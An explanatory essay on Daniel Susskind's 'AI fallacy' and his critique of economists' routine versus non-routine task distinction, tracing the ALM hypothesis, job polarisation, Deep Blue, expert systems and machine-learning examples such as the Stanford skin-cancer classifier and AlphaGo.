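# Daniel Susskind's "AI fallacy" and his critique of the routine versus non-routine task distinction

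## The routine and non-routine distinction, 2003 to 2015

Daniel Susskind is an economist who studies how technology, especially artificial intelligence, affects work. He is a research professor at King's College London and, since 2025, professor of business at Gresham College. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Susskind (2017) disputes the assumption that a machine can take over a task only if people can state the rules they follow when they do it. Economists had built about fifteen years of research on that assumption.

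The assumption goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor and Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard. Industries, firms and plants that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Economists called this skill-biased technical change, meaning that new technology raises the demand for educated workers relative to everyone else. Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that the phrase merely names the correlation. They thought that explaining why a computer should make a degree more valuable requires knowing what computers do and what people do with them.

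So they looked at workers' tasks instead of their education. They treated a job as a bundle of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. Economists now call this the task-based approach. Susskind describes it as splitting production into two stages, in which people and machines first perform tasks and the tasks then combine to make goods. The approach lets economists work out which of a worker's tasks a machine can take over, without assuming it must replace the whole worker.

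Autor and colleagues assumed that computers substitute for workers (do the work in their place) in tasks that follow explicit rules, which the paper calls routine, and complement workers (make their labour more productive) in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. The word "routine" is slightly misleading, because repetitive work can be non-routine. Mopping floors is very repetitive, but it counts as non-routine because nobody could write out the rules for doing it in an arbitrary room. Goos and Manning were already calling this view the ALM hypothesis, after its authors' initials, in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2004), and Susskind uses the same name.

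The 2003 paper sorts work into four cells, with these examples and predictions:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. *Substantial substitution.* | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. *Strong complementarities.* |
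| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. *Substantial substitution.* | Janitorial services, truck driving. *Limited opportunities for either.* |

Two more examples of non-routine work come in the text: steering a car through city traffic, and reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque. Most adults manage both without trouble. (Machines have since come to do both, and several other things that the authors classed as non-routine.)

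The reasoning behind the table goes like this:

1. A computer carries out stored instructions, which must settle in advance what it will do in each contingency.
2. Somebody has to write those instructions, and nobody can write down rules that nobody can state.
3. People do many things by skills whose rules they cannot state.
4. So computers cannot do those things, and people go on doing them.

The first premise draws on the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to produce a silk portrait of Jacquard. Modern computers are vastly cheaper and faster, but on this account they still follow programmed instructions, as the loom did. The third premise comes from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar does not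 make anyone a driver. Driving also takes what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people use but struggle to put into words.

Autor and colleagues were more careful than a summary of their argument suggests. They wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". They knew that engineers were developing neural networks, but remarked that such software had so far played little part in the computer revolution. They also saw that one can sometimes automate a manual task by simplifying its surroundings, as on an assembly line. In a footnote, they called it a fallacy to suppose that a computer must reproduce everything a person does to do that person's work. Their example was the cash machine, which does much of a teller's job although it cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

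The assumptions then go into a small model of the economy, with output

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ · Nᵝ

where R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. R and C simply add together, so a computer and a routine worker are interchangeable, and the routine wage cannot stay above the price of the computing power that does the same work. Let that price fall by 1 per cent. The routine wage falls by 1 per cent too, and the ratio of non-routine to routine wages rises by 1/β per cent, or 2 per cent if β is one half. Workers near the margin move to non-routine tasks. The economy ends up with more routine input than before, but computers supply all of the increase and replace the departed workers as well. Since graduates have the advantage in analysis and communication, demand shifts towards them, which is the thing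 that skill-biased technical change had left unexplained. Non-routine manual work stays outside the model, because computers neither replace it nor help it much.

### The evidence, 1960 to 1998

To test this, Autor and colleagues tracked what Americans did at work over several decades. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose five of these as proxies: mathematical reasoning for non-routine analytic tasks; responsibility for direction and planning for non-routine interactive tasks; working within set limits and tolerances for routine cognitive tasks; finger dexterity for routine manual tasks; and coordination of eye, hand and foot for non-routine manual tasks. They joined the scores to census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998, and expressed each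 as a percentile of its 1960 distribution.

Between 1970 and 1998 average interactive input rose by 11.5 percentile points and analytic input by 6.8. Routine cognitive input fell by 8.7 points and routine manual input by 4.3, although both had risen in the 1960s. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. There was no significant relationship of this kind in the 1960s, before computers can have mattered much. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, and a ten-point difference in the routine share predicts a gap of 19 percentile points in computer use by 1997. This relationship is in the expected direction but loose, as the routine share accounts for only about a tenth of the variation across 140 industries.

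The same shifts appear among workers with only a high-school diploma and within single occupations, so they cannot be explained just by computerising firms hiring more graduates, who do less routine work anyway. The Labor Department's handbook for 1976 described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers; by 2000 they were training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, those that adopted computers fastest between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary* lost the most routine cognitive work, but there was no such relationship for routine manual work.

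According to the abstract, the task changes attributed to computers explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates from 1970 to 1998. In the body of the paper, they explain 20 to 25 per cent of the shift over that period if only the movement of workers between occupations is counted. For 1980 to 1998, with changes inside occupations added, the range is 60 to 90 per cent. The working-paper version (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001) gave 30 to 40 per cent for 1970 to 1998. Autor, Levy and Murnane describe the 2003 estimates as "illustrative", since the calculations treat computer adoption as a cause of task change when firms decide on both together. The proxies are also rough. When the three economists replaced them with composites of related measures, the result for routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s, and interactive work showed a link with computerisation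 in the 1960s, when there should have been none.

The broad pattern still holds after these checks, and it is good evidence about the computers of the time, nearly all of which followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Data from 1960 to 1998 could not have shown whether a machine built on some other principle could do non-routine work.

### Job polarisation

Goos and Manning soon drew a prediction from the ALM hypothesis that Autor, Levy and Murnane had not developed. Cheap computing should reduce employment in middle-paid jobs while employment grows at both ends of the pay scale, a pattern Goos and Manning called job polarisation. If technology simply favoured skill, employment would instead grow faster in better-paid jobs. The ALM hypothesis implies a different pattern because routine work is in the middle of the pay scale. Bookkeeping and skilled craft jobs demand precision and were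 never the worst-paid work. Filling shelves requires only hand-eye coordination, which nearly everyone has but machines lack. In American data for 1983, 63 per cent of workers in the middle third of the wage distribution had jobs with above-average demands for routine cognitive skill. Jobs with above-average demands for non-routine cognitive skill employed 88 per cent of the top third and 17 per cent of the bottom third.

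They found it in Britain between the 1970s and 1999. Employment shares rose strongly in the best-paid fifth of jobs and modestly in the worst-paid tenth, while clerical and skilled manufacturing jobs declined. Autor (2014) reported in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 per cent of US employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. The share of employment in middle-wage occupations also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries for which he gave figures. Similar changes in such different countries suggest a common cause. Computers are an obvious candidate, though Autor was clear that trade, offshoring and weaker unions had also played a part.

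The 2003 model fits wages less well. Goos and Manning pointed out that pay in the worst jobs had fallen relative to pay in the middle, although rising demand should have raised it. The model also gives no reason for low-paid manual work to grow, since computers leave it largely unaffected. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, proposed an explanation from outside the model. As people get richer, they buy more restaurant meals, cleaning and care, which creates more of these jobs. But the jobs need little training, so workers who lose middle-paid jobs can move into them and hold wages down. This explanation is plausible and fits the American figures for 1999 to 2007, when service jobs grew quickly and their pay fell, though Autor called the part about displaced workers a "strong hunch".

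### Polanyi's paradox and the case for optimism

In the 2014 paper, Autor also named the obstacle in the original argument "Polanyi's paradox". People can crack an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse, write a persuasive paragraph or think up a hypothesis, but they cannot say how they do it, so no programmer can tell a computer how. People invented arithmetic and logic as formal tools and can write them down, whereas sight, movement and common sense evolved.

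Autor also made the second premise stricter. He wrote that a programmer must first fully understand the steps a task requires, and must then write a program that makes the machine "precisely simulate these steps". In 2003 the rules only had to be explicit. In the later version, as Susskind observes, they also had to reflect how a human does the task. By 2015 Autor allowed an exception for machines that infer rules from examples.

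Autor's main message in both papers was hopeful. He argued that the tasks machines cannot take over generally become more valuable when machines take over the tasks around them. He illustrates this with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a product fails if any one step in making it fails. Suppose there are ten steps, and nine of them each succeed 90 per cent of the time. All nine succeed together only 39 per cent of the time, so care taken over the tenth is usually wasted. If machines raise the success rate of each of the nine to 99 per cent, all nine succeed together 91 per cent of the time, and the person responsible for the tenth becomes far more valuable. Similarly, an excavator replaces most of a builder's digging and makes the builder's judgement about where to dig matter more.

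His best-known case is the bank teller, which he takes from work by James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers also rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. The example is less clear than it looks, because deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers shrank as a share of all employment.

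Autor also did not think that workers were guaranteed a pay rise when technology complemented labour. A labourer who can use a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses out when the excavator arrives. Where many people can supply the skill that has become valuable, competition from newcomers erases the wage gains. Buyers also have to want the extra output. Farming became far more productive over the twentieth century, but households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41 per cent to 2 per cent.

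The growth of professional, technical and managerial employment slowed markedly after 2000, which did not fit the theory that computers help most in those jobs. Autor considered whether machines had begun to replace highly educated workers. If they had, firms should have been spending heavily on computers, but in early 2014 investment in information equipment and software was 3.5 per cent of American GDP, a level last seen in 1995. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the price of computing had been falling and the same money bought more computing power. Autor suspected instead that the collapse of technology investment after the dot-com boom had caused the slowdown. He expected that polarisation would not continue much further, and thought that the difficulties of automating flexibility, judgement and common sense remained "immense".

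## The "AI fallacy" and the Pragmatist Revolution, from 2015

In the 1980s Richard Susskind, Daniel's father, held much the same view of computers that Autor, Levy and Murnane later brought into economics. He had written his Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence and law, and from 1986 to 1988 he helped build what he calls the world's first commercial AI system in law. *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* (Susskind and Susskind, 2017), a Gresham College lecture, describes how the system worked. It covered the Latent Damage Act 1986, a British statute on how long people have to sue. Under one of the Act's provisions, section 2 "shall not apply to an action to which this section applies".

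Richard Susskind worked with Phillip Capper, who had written the leading book on the subject, to turn Capper's expertise into a program built on a large decision tree. The user answered simple questions, and each answer determined the next question. The tree had more than two million possible paths, and at the end the program gave the date after which it was too late to sue. It cut hours of research to minutes, and Capper maintained that it did the job better than he did.

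Programmers call this an expert system. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explains that a "knowledge engineer" interviews experts and tries to put what they know into a program. McCarthy (2007) gives the example of MYCIN, a program from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, as long as its users kept within its limits. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or events in time.

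An expert system needs an expert who can explain what he does. A chess champion might offer a few tips, but would then appeal to intuition and experience, as would many doctors. The people who built these systems in the 1980s concluded that computers would handle whatever people could state as rules, and that the rest, which Polanyi called tacit knowledge, would stay with people. They thought no machine would ever beat the world chess champion. Expert systems faded for commercial reasons. They were expensive to build, lawyers who charged by the hour had little reason to finish sooner, and the web soon offered a cheaper way to publish legal guidance.

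### Deep Blue and the fallacy

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. An earlier version had lost to him the year before. Deep Blue searched possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, reports that a three-minute search covered every sequence about twelve moves deep, counting both players' moves, and followed some lines further.

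The Susskinds usually give Deep Blue's speed as 330 million moves a second, while other accounts give 200 million. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, in searches longer than a minute. Speeds near 200 million were typical of quiet positions, and 330 million was the maximum. The Susskinds compare their figure with the 100 or so moves that a great player can consider. This exaggerates the machine's usual speed but understates the gap between machine and player, because the machine's figure is for one second and the player's is for a whole turn. At its average speed, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes.

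Kasparov's inability to explain his play had therefore not protected him, since the machine could beat him without an explanation. In their book *The Future of the Professions* (2015), the Susskinds gave the name "AI fallacy" to the mistake they thought the 1980s researchers had made. The fallacy is the mistaken belief that a machine can match or beat experts only if its builders "replicate the thinking processes of human specialists". Susskind and Susskind (2018), a later paper with the same title as the book, repeats this definition, and the 2017 lecture gives it in almost the same words. Patrick Winston, an early AI researcher, wrote to them in a letter that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us".

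The AI fallacy is the belief that a machine must copy human thinking to match human experts at a task, so a single counterexample, such as Deep Blue, refutes it. That does not mean every task can be done another way, or that anyone will soon find out how. A lawyer who argues "I use judgement, machines have none, so machines cannot do my work" is reasoning badly, but the conclusion could still be true of some of the work.

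### What judgement is for

The Susskinds have a more specific reply to this lawyer. They think that "How could a machine ever exercise judgement?" is the wrong question, and they replace it with two others:

1. To what problem is judgement the solution? Their answer is uncertainty. People go to professionals when the facts are unclear, the law is ambiguous or they do not know what to do.
2. Can a machine handle that uncertainty better than a person can? In many cases, they say, it can, because it can draw on far more past experience.

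The Susskinds' example in the lecture is Lex Machina, a system that began at Stanford and now belongs to the legal publisher LexisNexis. It contains records of more than 100,000 cases, including the judge, the court, the law firms, the parties, and the size and nature of the claim. It uses these records to predict how a patent dispute will end, reportedly more accurately than many lawyers, without applying patent law. The Susskinds regard a company's chances of winning a lawsuit as a statistical question, although lawyers treat it as a legal one.

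They give no accuracy figures for Lex Machina, but their medical example has firmer support. A Stanford system compares a photograph of a skin lesion with patterns from 129,450 past cases, and it matched leading dermatologists in deciding whether the lesion was cancerous. In both examples, the machine reaches the answer without anything a professional would recognise as judgement.

The reply works well when the client wants a forecast or a classification. Clients also ask lawyers whether to settle, which argument to make and how much risk to take, and old verdicts are less directly useful for these questions. Predictions from past cases are also less reliable when the new case is unlike them, which is often when people most want advice.

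### Purists and pragmatists

In *A World Without Work* (2020), Daniel Susskind extended the argument into a history of AI. Purists tried to build intelligent machines by copying human anatomy, human reasoning or the rules people follow. Pragmatists cared only how well a machine did the task. Susskind calls the move from purist to pragmatist methods the Pragmatist Revolution, and dates it to Deep Blue's victory.

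In *Preparing for a world without work*, an extract from the book, Susskind describes a range of "Capability Mountains", with human beings on one summit. A machine could reach that summit by a different path or climb other peaks, some of them higher, but people assume that it must follow the path they took. Natural selection has explored only a tiny fraction of the possible designs for a capable machine, and engineers are now exploring others, using computing power instead of evolutionary time.

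Susskind concludes that people can build machines that outperform them without first solving the mysteries of the brain and mind, and that there is no reason to treat human ability as the limit of what machines can do. Chess supports both conclusions, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though its builders had no theory of his mind. But the fact that machines can surpass people does not tell anyone how long it will take them to do so at a particular task, and Susskind's account is of little help in forecasting which tasks machines will do next.

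### Was 1997 the turning point?

The history is mixed, but some of it supports Susskind. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the first conference on AI, conjectured that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, quote this as evidence that modelling the human mind has been AI's central ambition since the 1940s. The builders of expert systems in the 1980s also deliberately copied rules from people.

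McCarthy, however, was a Dartmouth organiser but not a purist in Susskind's sense. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) wrote that the field had had to define AI as making computers solve problems "that people are called intelligent for solving". This definition leaves the method open. He treated the systematic comparison of programs with people as the speciality of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their collaborators at Carnegie-Mellon. By 2007 he was saying explicitly that researchers were free to use methods that nobody observes in people.

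McCarthy nevertheless disliked brute force. In 2007 he complained that chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding, as if geneticists had given up studying fruit flies in order to race them. He also thought that some problems call for particular methods, whoever solves them. If a chess player has found a good move, and then sees that the opponent has a strong reply to another, the player doesn't need to study the other replies to that second move. McCarthy noticed in 1956 that programs could save work this way. He argued that any good player must do something equivalent, "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian". A machine may therefore use the same method as people even though nobody copied it from them.

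Chess programmers had turned to brute force long before 1997. Early programs examined a few plausible moves in each position, roughly as people do. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their champion program to examine every legal move. They called this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*). The new program won that year's North American computer championship, and a successor won the world computer championship in 1977. At the 1980 world championship, a fast searcher called Belle beat one of the last selective programs. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, considered this the best evidence yet that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge, but added that the AI community still did not readily accept the idea.

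Marsland's remark suggests that a fairer version of Susskind's history would say that many researchers did resist methods that looked nothing like thought, but that the successful alternative was already more than twenty years old when Deep Blue made it famous.

Deep Blue also owed much to human chess players. It scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and its builders created and tuned most of these by hand. They spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches on this scoring, partly to correct faults that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed in test games. Benjamin and three other grandmasters helped compile an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Beyond the book, a database of 700,000 games biased the machine towards moves that grandmasters had played. The builders also made it search some lines more deeply than others,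 because strong human players can calculate well beyond the depth that any uniform search could reach.

So the Susskinds' usual phrase, "brute processing power", leaves out much of what made Deep Blue strong. Deep Blue still refutes the AI fallacy, since nobody reproduced a grandmaster's thinking in it. But its programmers wrote in much of the knowledge that grandmasters could explain, and its speed made up for the knowledge they couldn't put into words.

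Neural networks are harder to classify because they consist of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, so they look like an attempt to copy human anatomy. Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, still counts modern image recognition as pragmatist, because the systems find statistical patterns in millions of labelled pictures and do not mimic human vision. In the annual ImageNet contest, where programs identify objects in photographs, the winner first outperformed people in 2015, identifying 96 per cent correctly, and the 2017 winner reached 98 per cent.

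Susskind uses "pragmatist" to describe both how engineers judge a machine and where its design came from. His classification is reasonable in the first sense but less convincing in the second. The first sense is also very broad. If any system that engineers judge by results is pragmatist, then nearly every commercial system qualifies, and the claim that the pragmatists triumphed means little. His argument about the AI fallacy still holds, because even if borrowing an idea from the brain helped, that does not make copying people the only way.

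### Can prediction replace theory?

Felin and Holweg agree with the Susskinds that machines and minds work differently, but they see the difference as a limit on machines. In their account, a language model learns which words tend to go together in past texts, so it can only restate what people already know. They imagine a model in 1633 trained on everything written until then. They say it would reject Galileo's claim that the earth moves round the sun, because texts that put the earth at the centre vastly outnumbered the rest.

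People, by contrast, can believe something before the evidence favours it, and then look for the evidence. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry. Their main example is powered flight. The Wright brothers broke the problem down into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run. The objection gives a reason why producing new knowledge should require causal theorising, so it does not simply commit the AI fallacy. Felin and Holweg concluded that language models could not produce new knowledge except by fluke, though they allow in a footnote that future AI might replicate the human abilities they describe.

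Results in mathematics have since made that conclusion out of date. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved it that month and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This is close to the Galileo test, because a system that could only repeat the prevailing view would be expected to support the conjecture.

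By July the AI model Fable had also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. His remark counts against both Felin and Holweg's appeal to flukes and the Susskinds' habit of explaining machine success by raw processing power.

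The mathematical results show that a machine can depart from accepted opinion and be right, which Felin and Holweg thought its design ruled out. The results do not answer the part of the objection about experiments, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas the Wright brothers had to produce data that did not yet exist. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), published in the same journal as Felin and Holweg's paper, describes AI as "rapidly evolving" but still cites them when it lists causal reasoning among AI's limitations.

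### How the term spread, and how it changed

The term reached a wider public through Susskind and Susskind (2016), *Technology Will Replace Many Doctors, Lawyers, and Other Professionals*, which Harvard Business Review published that October. The article answers professionals who think machines cannot replace them with the empirical claim that much professional work, when broken into parts, is routine and requires no judgement or empathy. It also argues that these professionals commit the AI fallacy, which Susskind and Susskind now describe as the view that machines can outperform the best professionals only if they "copy how these professionals work".

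HR Magazine's report on Daniel Susskind's talk at a 2019 conference on workplace learning described the AI fallacy as the belief that "the only way machines can be intelligent is through replicating human skills". In November 2023 he spoke at the annual conference of the CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers. HR Magazine's report on that talk, *Asking if AI is smarter than us is the wrong approach*, still gives the fallacy its original meaning, but opens with a different misconception, that machines will automate only blue-collar work.

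By October 2025 the two had merged. UNLEASH's *There are going to be lots of jobs for people to do* (2025), a report from another personnel conference, opens with the belief that machines can't do white-collar work and calls this "an AI fallacy". Later it quotes Susskind giving the old definition, so the change seems to be largely the reporter's. In his January 2026 lecture, Susskind keeps to the original idea and describes economists who thought that machines must copy human reasoning as "old-fashioned purists".

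The two meanings of "AI fallacy" are easy to confuse. According to Legal Futures, Richard Susskind told a legal policy forum that lawyers say their work requires thought and creativity, that machines have neither, and "therefore I'm safe". The fallacy is the unstated premise of that argument, but the newer usage applies the name to the conclusion. People can think white-collar jobs are safe for other reasons, such as expecting demand for professional work to grow. *Automating the Professions*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, accused the Susskinds of assuming that the amount of legal work is fixed, so that lawyers lose whatever work machines take. The Susskinds had denied this in their 2015 book, but argued that machines might be better placed to do the new work too. The reviewer replied that people might be better placed, and exposing the AI fallacy does not settle which side is right.

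### Outcome-thinking

Richard Susskind has developed a related idea. In 2017 he told two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, Richard Susskind (2018) makes the more general argument that clients want the results professionals bring, and will switch when something else delivers them more cheaply or conveniently. If an affordable vaccine prevented all cancers, nobody would restrict it to keep oncologists in work.

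Outcome-thinking goes further than the AI fallacy, which concerns different ways of doing the same task, because the task itself may disappear. No robot is about to make a closing speech in court, but an online court has no closing speeches, because the parties send their evidence and arguments to a human judge electronically. Richard Susskind therefore calls it "deeply flawed" to list a profession's present tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. His son Daniel relies on the task-based approach in his economics, although he too rejects the division of tasks into routine and non-routine.

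Richard Susskind admits three limits. First, some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, though he struggles to find an example. Second, a new system may depend on supplies from the old one, and would eventually run short if the old one were abolished. Third, what clients want may differ from what they need. This last limit seems more serious than he allows, since people often consult a professional because they do not know what outcome to ask for.

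The historian Janet Abbate criticised his wider approach in a review of his 2025 book, *How to Think About AI*. In a passage quoted in *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (Naughton, 2026), she objects that he "leaves little room for human agency" and never asks how people might design AI differently or take control of it from large corporations. Her criticism applies fairly well to outcome-thinking, because the 2018 essay mostly leaves the choice between professionals and machines to the market. It applies less well to the Susskinds' joint work. In their 2018 paper, they deny that technology fixes the future, ask whether people should keep making some decisions, such as turning off life support, and warn that technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers of expertise.

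## Susskind's case against the distinction, 2016 to 2022

Daniel Susskind first used the AI fallacy argument against other economists in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016). He kept the task-based approach but rejected the ALM hypothesis, because machines were already doing work that, under the hypothesis, they could not do. He reworked a chapter of the thesis as an Oxford discussion paper in 2017, revised it twice in 2018 and published it in *Economics Bulletin* in 2019. The core argument stayed the same throughout, but the strength of his claims varied.

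### The failed forecasts

The 2017 paper opens with three predictions that soon proved wrong. Autor, Levy and Murnane had named driving as a task computers could not readily do, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. In a 2013 paper, Autor and David Dorn said the same of taking orders and waiting at tables. Later that year two American restaurant chains, Chili's and Applebee's, announced they were installing 100,000 tablets so that customers could order and pay on them. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example, and an app for identifying birds came out the same year.

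Some of these cases are better evidence than others. The early driverless cars had a low level of autonomy, as Susskind says in a footnote that thanks Frank Levy for the point. The tablets hardly count against the ALM hypothesis. Customers choose from a menu on the screen, so the tablet does not have to work out what they want and can record the choice by rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Autor and colleagues had already said that firms can automate a task by simplifying its surroundings. The bird app is a better case, because recognising things by sight is just the kind of skill Polanyi had in mind, although the app works from a photograph. The thesis adds Polanyi's own opening example, picking out a familiar face among a million. By 2014, software could beat people at recognising faces in some tests.

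In *Technological Unemployment*, a chapter for a handbook on AI governance, Susskind (2021) conceded that machines had only partly taken over these tasks. The app still could not identify some birds, and all cars still needed some human attention. He based his argument on the trend instead.

How much the forecasts matter depends on the meaning of the ALM hypothesis, which economists have used in two ways, often within the same paper. The weak reading is that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones. The strong reading is that they can do routine tasks but cannot do non-routine ones. Susskind attacks the strong reading because most of the formal models depend on it. In the April 2018 revision, he lists three of these models, including the original from 2003. They assume that every good requires at least one task that only a person can do, so production always requires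 workers, however far technology advances.

A single non-routine task done by a machine would refute the strong reading, but the weak reading can hold despite many such cases, and it is all that the American task data for 1960 to 1998 ever supported. In 2017 Susskind suggested that even the weak reading fails for some tasks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had written that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. People can seldom explain judgements they make that fast, so if Ng is right, tacit knowledge would be a sign that a task is easy to automate. The June 2018 draft omits this suggestion.

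### Two explanations

By the time Susskind was writing, Autor and others accepted that machines could do some non-routine tasks, but explained this in a way that preserved the ALM hypothesis. On this view, which Susskind calls the first explanation, people follow rules when they drive or make a diagnosis, but cannot state them. A machine that learns from examples of their work infers those rules and makes them explicit, so the task was more routine than anyone had realised.

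Dana Remus and Frank Levy applied this to the courts in *Can Robots be Lawyers?* (2016). Because judges reach decisions tacitly, a decision may not feel routine to them. But a program that analyzes past cases can express the decision as a mathematical combination of a case's features and use that formula to predict the next one.

Susskind's second explanation is that machines now do non-routine tasks by following rules that need not resemble the ones people follow, whether stated or tacit. He also cites court predictions, mentioning in the thesis a program that forecasts US Supreme Court decisions without trying to copy a lawyer's judgement. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different people. The program may well capture something of how judges decide, but it does the work of the lawyer who used to make the forecast, and it need not reason as that lawyer does.

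In 2017 Susskind called the first explanation "incomplete" and allowed that it might be right about some tasks. In the June draft of *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018), he called it "mistaken". The abstract of the published article, *Re-thinking the capabilities of technology in economics* (Susskind, 2019), is almost the same as the draft's. In it he wrote that economists had "severely" underestimated machines, whereas in the 2017 abstract he had written only that they often underestimated them. By 2021 he again allowed that a machine might pick up some of the tacit rules that people use. The milder position is better because his core argument does not require the first explanation to be false.

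### What the argument proves

In Susskind's core argument, automating a task requires a set of rules by which a machine can do it. The rules a machine could follow outnumber the rules people follow. So even if people cannot state the rules they use for a task, a machine may be able to do it by following different ones.

Susskind was attacking the assumption that a machine would need the rules humans follow, and he found it among both AI's critics and its builders. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in the 1970s that computers could not play chess well or recognise family resemblances, because people do not seem to follow strict rules when they do these things. The engineers who built expert systems were more hopeful about how much human skill they could write down.

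The argument is valid, and it removes the main reason economists had given for thinking that non-routine tasks were safe from automation. It does not show that a suitable set of rules exists for any particular task, that anyone will find it, or that using it will cost less than paying a person. In the thesis, Susskind went further, writing that "in the limit everything is routinisable at a cost". The argument does not support that claim, and in the later papers he claims only that machines will probably be able to do far more tasks in future than in the past. In UnHerd, a British online magazine, a critical reviewer of his 2020 book argued that methods that succeed at games with clear rules and at recognising patterns may fail elsewhere, and called it "just an assumption" that there is an algorithm to be found for almost any human work.

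The same reviewer doubted that AI had done anything new. Few people can draw a near-perfect circle freehand, and nobody can teach the skill by instructions, but a child can draw one with a pair of compasses. This is a good example of Susskind's own principle, and it shows that the principle applied long before machine learning. It also shows that the principle is a poor guide to the pace of automation, because compasses did not put draughtsmen out of work.

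Another objection is that Autor, Levy and Murnane had already seen this in their 2003 footnote about the cash machine. Susskind quotes the footnote in 2017 and replies that economists had noticed that machines work differently from people but had not seen what this implies for the rules machines follow. The reply is fair, because the footnote is about leaving out parts of a worker's job, whereas Susskind's point is that a machine can do the same thing by another method. But his criticism fits Autor's stricter 2014 version of the distinction better than the 2003 original.

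### The skin-cancer classifier

Susskind's main medical example, the Stanford skin-cancer system, shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. Its developers trained a neural network on 129,450 images, then tested it against 21 dermatologists on new ones.

In the 2018 versions, Susskind misleadingly describes the system as searching its database for past cases that resemble the new one. A neural network adjusts a large set of numbers during training, then uses them to classify a new picture without looking up the old pictures. His 2017 description, in which training on the images yields a set of diagnostic "rules", was more accurate.

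The first explanation is that dermatologists recognise a melanoma by a rule they can't state exactly, and the network learns that rule from many examples. The second is that the network finds its own patterns in the images, whether or not dermatologists use them.

Dermatologists labelled the images used to train the network, according to Andre Esteva and colleagues' paper *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017). The network therefore learned to reproduce doctors' diagnoses, so the first explanation could well be right. The researchers then tested it against the 21 dermatologists on images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. A biopsy gives a standard of accuracy that does not depend on a doctor's visual judgement, but it does not show how the network reached its answer, because many different rules would give the same answers on the same images.

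Some of the training images included a ruler, and doctors are more likely to measure a mark that worries them. Several of the system's developers warned that it might partly be detecting rulers. Susskind discusses the problem in a footnote and notes that the system still seemed to do better than doctors on images it had not seen before. Dermatologists do not diagnose cancer by looking for a ruler, so a rule of this kind would be unlike a human one, as the second explanation predicts. But the rule would still depend on human judgement, because it would work only if a doctor had already found the mark suspicious.

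The board game Go is a clearer case. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It played its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line from the edge, which players had long considered bad play, and it won the game. That version had learned partly from 30 million moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of games against itself. Because it had no human games to learn from, it could not have inferred the players' tacit rules, so the first explanation cannot account for its skill.

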